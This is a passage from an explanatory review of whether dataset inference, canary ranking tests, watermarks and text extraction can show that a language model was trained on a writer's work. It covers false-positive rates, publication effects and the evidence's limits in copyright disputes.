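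The synthetic version did better when Zarzecki and colleagues used the held-out texts released by its developers, which came from generators trained on nearly all the available text. The AUC of the text-only classifier fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the false positives disappeared. But the test detected training in only 7 of 16 cases, and in none of the eight that involved Common Crawl or StackExchange. Zhao and colleagues had reported success on the same four parts of the dataset at the same four model sizes. Zarzecki and colleagues used default settings throughout, so features and outlier rules chosen to suit each model may explain some of the difference.

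### Held-out strings that match by construction

For a few kinds of data, the arbiter can generate held-out examples with no distribution shift. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses random strings in a fixed format, such as cryptographic hashes, that already occur in the suspect texts. The arbiter generates new strings in the same format and ranks each real one among them by how strongly the model's outputs suggest it was in the training data.

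If the model has never trained on a real string, that string is equally likely to take any rank among generated ones. When ranked with 99 generated strings, for example, it has a 1% chance of looking the most like training data. A test over many strings checks whether the real ones rank high too often, using a significance threshold of 0.01. On strings from outside the training data, most membership features performed close to chance, as expected without a distribution shift. The approach could suit a software developer whose code contains many such strings, but novels have few or none.

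## Whether the test can prove that a model was trained on the data

Commercial developers rarely disclose their training data, so nobody can check the test's answers on their models as researchers did with Pythia. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that neither membership inference nor dataset inference can prove anything about such a model. (The first author is not the Zhang behind Min-K%++.) By proof they mean evidence that would convince a third party, such as a judge. Their argument has four steps:

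1. A proof needs a known limit on the false-positive rate.
2. That rate depends on how models trained without the data would behave.
3. Nobody outside the company can train such models. Outsiders know neither the rest of the training data nor the exact procedure, and training a large model again would cost too much even if they did.
4. The false-positive rate therefore has no known limit, and the developer can plausibly deny the accusation.

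The second step needs a definition of "trained without the data". It could cover every possible training set that lacks the writer's book, including sets with near-copies of it. Zhang and colleagues narrow it down with an imaginary coin flip. Suppose the developer has collected a dataset D that contains the disputed data x, which may be one passage or a whole collection. The developer then flips a fair coin. On heads, the developer removes x and trains on the remainder, D₀. On tails, the developer trains on everything, D₁. The two hypotheses are

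H₀: the developer trained the model f on D₀

H₁: the developer trained the model f on D₁

and the false-positive rate is

FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S | H₀], where f comes from training on D₀.

The t-test's null hypothesis concerns only the mean scores of the suspect and held-out sets. Concluding that the developer trained on the book also requires assuming that nothing except training could have made those means differ.

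The first two steps of the argument are hard to dispute, and the third is true of most commercial models. But the fourth follows only if retraining is the only way to limit the false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues themselves describe a ranking test that limits this rate to a known level without retraining. It works if someone chose the suspect text at random from a set of alternatives, and if a model that did not train on the text is independent of that choice. So the dispute is largely about whether dataset inference can meet these two conditions.

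### Randomness over texts and over training runs

A tester who cannot retrain the model might instead estimate the test's false positive rate by running it on texts that the model has certainly not seen and counting how many it wrongly flags. Zhang and colleagues use a "bad model" to show that this estimate can be far off.

Suppose that when a developer trains a model without the text x, the model's loss on x is 0 in half of all training runs and 1 in the other half. On every other unseen text, the loss is always 1. The tester accuses the developer if the loss on x is below 0.5. If the tester estimates the false-positive rate by applying this rule to the other unseen texts, the estimate is 0, no matter how many texts the tester uses. The true rate is 1/2, because half of the training runs without x produce a loss of 0 on x.

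The estimate varies the text given to one model, although the definition requires different models tested on the same text. The t-test's p-value has the same limitation. It accounts for how much the gap between the printed passages and the drafts would vary with a different sample of passages, but not with a different training run. Pooling a thousand passages does not necessarily help, since a model could by chance predict one book's style well throughout. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about results on Pythia, which establish a low false-positive rate only for the models and datasets tested.

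The example is deliberately extreme. The OLMo 2 experiment gives some idea of how much real training runs vary. Banaei and colleagues compared two official runs of the model's final training stage, which used the same data in a different order. On documents that neither run had trained on, the log-probability per token differed by 0.0001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0075. The average training effect was 0.0221. If the differences between runs are independent across documents, the average over 100 documents would have a standard deviation of 0.00075, so the order of the data could hardly explain a gap as large as the training effect.

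This result is reassuring for collections of texts but less so for single texts, where Hayes and colleagues found that the random seed could change the verdict. The comparison covers only the last 50 billion tokens of training for one small model, and both runs started from the same checkpoint, so two full training runs might differ more.

### The effect of publication

One way to choose comparison texts is to take them from just after the model's cutoff date and compare them with texts from just before it, which keeps the shift in subject and style small. Zhang and colleagues object that this can prove something only about texts published shortly before the cutoff. The official date may also be wrong, and it applies only to the newest data the developer collected. OpenLLaMA, for example, has a cutoff of February 2023, but its developers could have collected their arXiv papers much earlier.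 A test on papers from the final month would then find nothing, even if the developers had trained on all the older ones.

Unpublished drafts avoid the problem with dates, but they differ from finished work. Zhang and colleagues raise another objection, which they say Maini and colleagues overlooked. Publishing a text can change what other people write. Reviewers quote a book, encyclopedias summarise it and fans discuss its characters, and a developer can train on all of this without training on the book. Nobody quotes or reviews the drafts, so the printed version can have a lower loss than the drafts even if the model wasn't trained on the book.

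In their example, J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random from a list, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". The two versions of the book would then be identically distributed, as dataset inference requires. But if a developer removed every excerpt from the books and trained only on material such as Wikipedia, the model would still predict the published version more easily than the one about Leo Osborne, because it would have learned about Harry Potter from other pages. To compare the versions fairly, someone would have to simulate a world in which Rowling published the other one, by replacing every mention of Harry Potter on the web, adjusting the popular culture that came from the books, and training the model again.

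Even a little indirect knowledge could matter. Suppose a 100-token passage contains a one-token invented name twice, and the model has learned from reviews to give that name a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.02. The loss falls by 2.303 at each mention, which lowers the average loss over the passage by 0.046 per token. That is about twice the average effect of training once on a whole document in the OLMo 2 experiment.

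The example exaggerates the problem for a typical writer, whose drafts probably use the same names as the finished book. Reviews then help the model predict both versions, so much of their effect cancels out. The effect of quotations does not cancel, nor does that of summaries if the writer changed the plot between draft and print. A book that hardly anyone has quoted or reviewed would have little effect on other texts. Zhang and colleagues do not measure the effect for any book.

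The OLMo 2 experiment shows that a model can learn a good deal about documents it has never seen. About 90% of the tokens that Banaei and colleagues inserted came from arXiv papers. Other arXiv papers, which the model did not train on, gained 0.0421 per token relative to the official model. The papers in the training data gained only 0.0232 more than their held-out partners. Most of the gain that might suggest the model had trained on a particular arXiv paper therefore came from training on similar papers.

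This spillover does not measure the publication effect, because it comes from related papers, not from quotations or reviews, and would cancel out in a comparison of equally similar texts. But it shows that indirect effects can be larger than the direct one. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials.

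### Synthetic held-out texts and publication

The same objection applies to the held-out texts that Zhao and colleagues generate with a language model. A synthetic continuation is new, so nobody has quoted it, whereas the real continuation may appear in reviews and on other websites. Comparing two classifiers does not remove this difference. The text-only classifier learns from the passages alone, which do not show which sentences are widely quoted. Only the combined classifier also receives the suspect model's outputs. If quotations make the real passages easier for the suspect model to predict, the combined classifier can do better than the text-only one, and the method counts that improvement as evidence that the model was trained on the data.

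The published experiments only partly test this. The blog posts were newer than the model's original training data, so that data could not contain quotations from them. The Pile experiment is more informative, because its non-members were mostly public texts that other people could have copied before the Pile's creators collected their data. The method produced no false positives on these texts at the 0.05 threshold, which suggests that the publication effect is modest for ordinary web text and a model with 1 billion parameters. It does not show that the effect would be modest for a bestseller. Some of the lowest p-values for non-members were on code and court opinions, which people often copy or quote, although Zhao and colleagues did not test whether copying was the cause.

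The original Pythia experiment cannot test the effect because the training and validation texts were both generally public, and other people could have quoted either.

Supporters of dataset inference have so far responded mainly to the shortage of comparable held-out data. Zhao and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2024 method, cite the position paper on that shortage and on distribution shift, but do not answer the argument about publication. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, which shares an author with both papers, applies a similar approach to images. It generates altered versions of the suspect images and estimates what fraction of the originals the developer used. The altered images are new too, so the same objection applies. The experiments also leave out the case in which the developer used none of the images, on the grounds that ordinary dataset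 inference already handles it, so they do not measure how often the method would wrongly indicate that a developer had used them.

### When the test can still be evidence

Dataset inference works best when an arbiter controls the split before publication. Suppose a writer has twenty finished essays and arranges them in ten pairs with similar subjects and lengths. The arbiter flips a coin for each pair to decide which essay the writer publishes, and seals the other. They later test a new model on all twenty.

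If publishing the essays had no effect on the model, each coin could have landed the other way without changing any of the scores. The arbiter can calculate the result for all 1,024 outcomes of the ten flips and see how unusual the real one is. If the published essay looks more like a member in every pair, the p-value is 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The calculation needs no retraining and does not assume that the texts are independent. It also avoids the bad-model problem, because the randomness comes from the coins and the model can stay fixed. Banaei and colleagues used this kind of test but inserted their documents directly into the training data instead of publishing them.

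A low p-value would then be good evidence that publishing the essays affected the model. It would not show whether the developer trained on the essays themselves or on pages that quoted them. Under the coin-flip definition, the second case is a false positive, because removing an essay from the dataset leaves the quotations in place. Someone who cared only whether the model was trained on the writer's words might count it as a correct result. Quotation is an unlikely explanation for essays with few readers, and the arbiter can search the web for copies, but it may be the most likely explanation for a famous book.

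Disclosure by the developer can also strengthen the evidence. If the developer set aside a random part of the disputed source before training, as the Pile's creators did, those texts make excellent held-out data because they come from the same source and people have had the same opportunity to quote them. If the developer discloses the entire training set, the arbiter can search it for the book, and the test is then useful mainly for checking that the disclosure is complete.

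With a disclosed training procedure, the arbiter could also train a reference model. In the OLMo 2 experiment, a reference trained on the same data in a different order did almost as well as the twin model. For an 80% chance of detection, a collection test would need 14 pairs of documents with this reference, 13 with the twin, and 87 with the public checkpoint from before the final stage. The estimate for the reference is optimistic because it was trained on the official data mixture rather than one an outsider had reconstructed. Banaei and colleagues also retrained only the final stage, since repeating the earlier 4 trillion tokens of training was beyond their budget. Zhang and colleagues' point about cost therefore holds even for a small, fully documented model.

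Commercial chat models also go through post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and answer helpfully. Post-training does not seem to erase the evidence. When Banaei and colleagues ran the official post-training procedure on both of their models, the average effect of training on a document fell by only 11%, though individual documents became harder to identify (the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697).

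### Ranking randomly chosen inserts

The ranking test that Zhang and colleagues recommend uses a canary, a meaningless string that the writer adds to her text. She first defines a set X of possible strings, such as all nine-digit numbers. She then draws one string x from X at random, hides it in the web page and publishes the page. Later, the arbiter computes the model's loss on every string in X. If x is among the k strings with the lowest loss, the arbiter concludes that the developer trained on it.

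The limit on the false-positive rate follows in three steps:

1. Take any fixed model whose developer did not train on x. At most k of the strings in X can have a rank of k or better.
2. The writer chose x uniformly at random, and the model does not depend on her choice. The chance that she chose one of those strings is therefore at most k/|X|, where |X| is the number of strings in the set.
3. This holds for every such model, so it also holds on average over all possible training runs.

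Hence

FPR ≤ k/|X|.

With 1,000 possible strings and k = 10, the false-positive rate is at most 1%, no matter how the developer trained the model. If X is too large to rank in full, the arbiter can estimate the rank from a random sample.

The limit holds even for the bad model. Suppose X has 100 strings, k is 1 and ties are broken at random. One of the strings is the odd one, with a loss of 0 in half of all training runs. If the writer happens to choose that string, the false-positive rate is 50.5%. If she chooses any of the other 99, it is 0.5%, because they can rank first only when all the losses are equal. The average is

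0.01 × 0.505 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.01,

which is exactly k/|X|. The odd string is still a danger, but the writer has only a 1% chance of choosing it.

The proof fails if the choice of the string x affects the model other than through training on the writer's data, so x should be meaningless. People quote memorable sentences, but they are unlikely to repeat a random number hidden in the code of a web page. Hashes and other identifiers that occur naturally in software are also random, but other pages may copy them. A high rank would then show that the developer trained on some copy of the hash, but not necessarily the one in the writer's files.

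The limit also does not guarantee that the test will detect real training. A developer's cleaning software may delete hidden text, and a model may learn little from a string it sees once. In the OLMo 2 experiment, artificial texts, including random tokens and shuffled words, gained more on average from training than real documents did, but their scores were unstable, so their AUC was only 0.645. Putting the same canary on many pages should help, because the effect of training on arXiv papers grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32.

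### Watermarks and extraction

A watermark spreads the random choice through the whole text. In Zhang and colleagues' version, a secret random key divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the writer uses a language model to reword her text so that it contains more green words. A model trained on the text may then prefer green words too. In their example, a passage that would normally contain about 9 green tokens has 28, which would happen without the watermark with a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. This is evidence only that the passage carries the watermark, and detecting the trace in a trained model is harder. Zhang and colleagues report that detection works when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked, but a single book is a far smaller share of a modern training set.

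*STAMP Your Content* (2025) combines a watermark with held-out texts. The writer publishes one watermarked rephrasing and keeps other versions private for comparison. According to the paper, this cannot help with texts already online, and existing statistical methods may share the limitation, because a valid null hypothesis requires knowing how the data was produced. Rephrasing can also introduce errors, which may deter a novelist more than a company that publishes product manuals.

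Extraction needs no preparation. If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, Zhang and colleagues argue, chance is not a credible explanation. They give a rough limit on the false-positive rate,

FPR ≲ |P| / |U|,

where |P| is the number of prompts the investigator tries and |U| is the number of plausible continuations, all assumed to be about equally likely. If each of 50 tokens had two plausible options, there would be about 10¹⁵ continuations, and after 1,000 prompts the limit would be about 10⁻¹². The prompt "1 2 3 4" has only one obvious continuation, so completing it proves nothing. In practice nobody can count the plausible continuations, so the limit is more of a guide than a calculation.

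The publication effect can also mislead people who use watermarks or extraction. A quotation carries the watermark, and a model can learn a famous paragraph from websites that quote it. It is much harder to explain through quotations how a model could reproduce most of a book.

| Method | Preparation before publication | Works for books already in print | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference with a random split | Draw at random which texts to publish | No | Other people may quote the published texts |
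| Ranking test | Insert a randomly chosen string | No | The developer may remove the string |
| Watermark | Reword the text using a secret key | No | The signal from one book may be too weak |
| Extraction | None | Yes | Most books are hard to extract |

A writer whose book is already in print can use only extraction from this table. She can still run ordinary dataset inference with her drafts, but that test's false-positive rate is unknown.

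### Use in court

None of the papers on dataset inference cited here reports that a court or regulator had relied on the method by October 2026, though such a case may exist. Courts can decide copyright disputes over training data on other evidence. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US federal court held that Anthropic's use of books for training did not violate copyright law. According to *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026), the decision relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model. Ertan and colleagues expect technical evidence to matter more when a developer admits nothing, but consider membership inference insufficient on its own.

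Zhang and colleagues mention authors who sued OpenAI and cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books as evidence that OpenAI had trained on them. This evidence is weak, because the model could have learned the plots from Wikipedia.

Zhao and colleagues see dataset inference as especially useful during discovery, the stage before a trial when each side can demand evidence from the other. A low p-value could support a request to search the developer's training data, and the search could then settle whether the model was trained on the disputed data. A false positive at this stage would take up the developer's time and expose some confidential information, but would not by itself make the developer lose the case.

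Even a reliable yes-or-no answer might not settle a copyright case. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* points out that US courts deciding whether a use is fair must consider how much of the work the defendant used. Dataset inference can suggest that a developer trained on some of a writer's passages, but not whether it used three chapters or the whole book.
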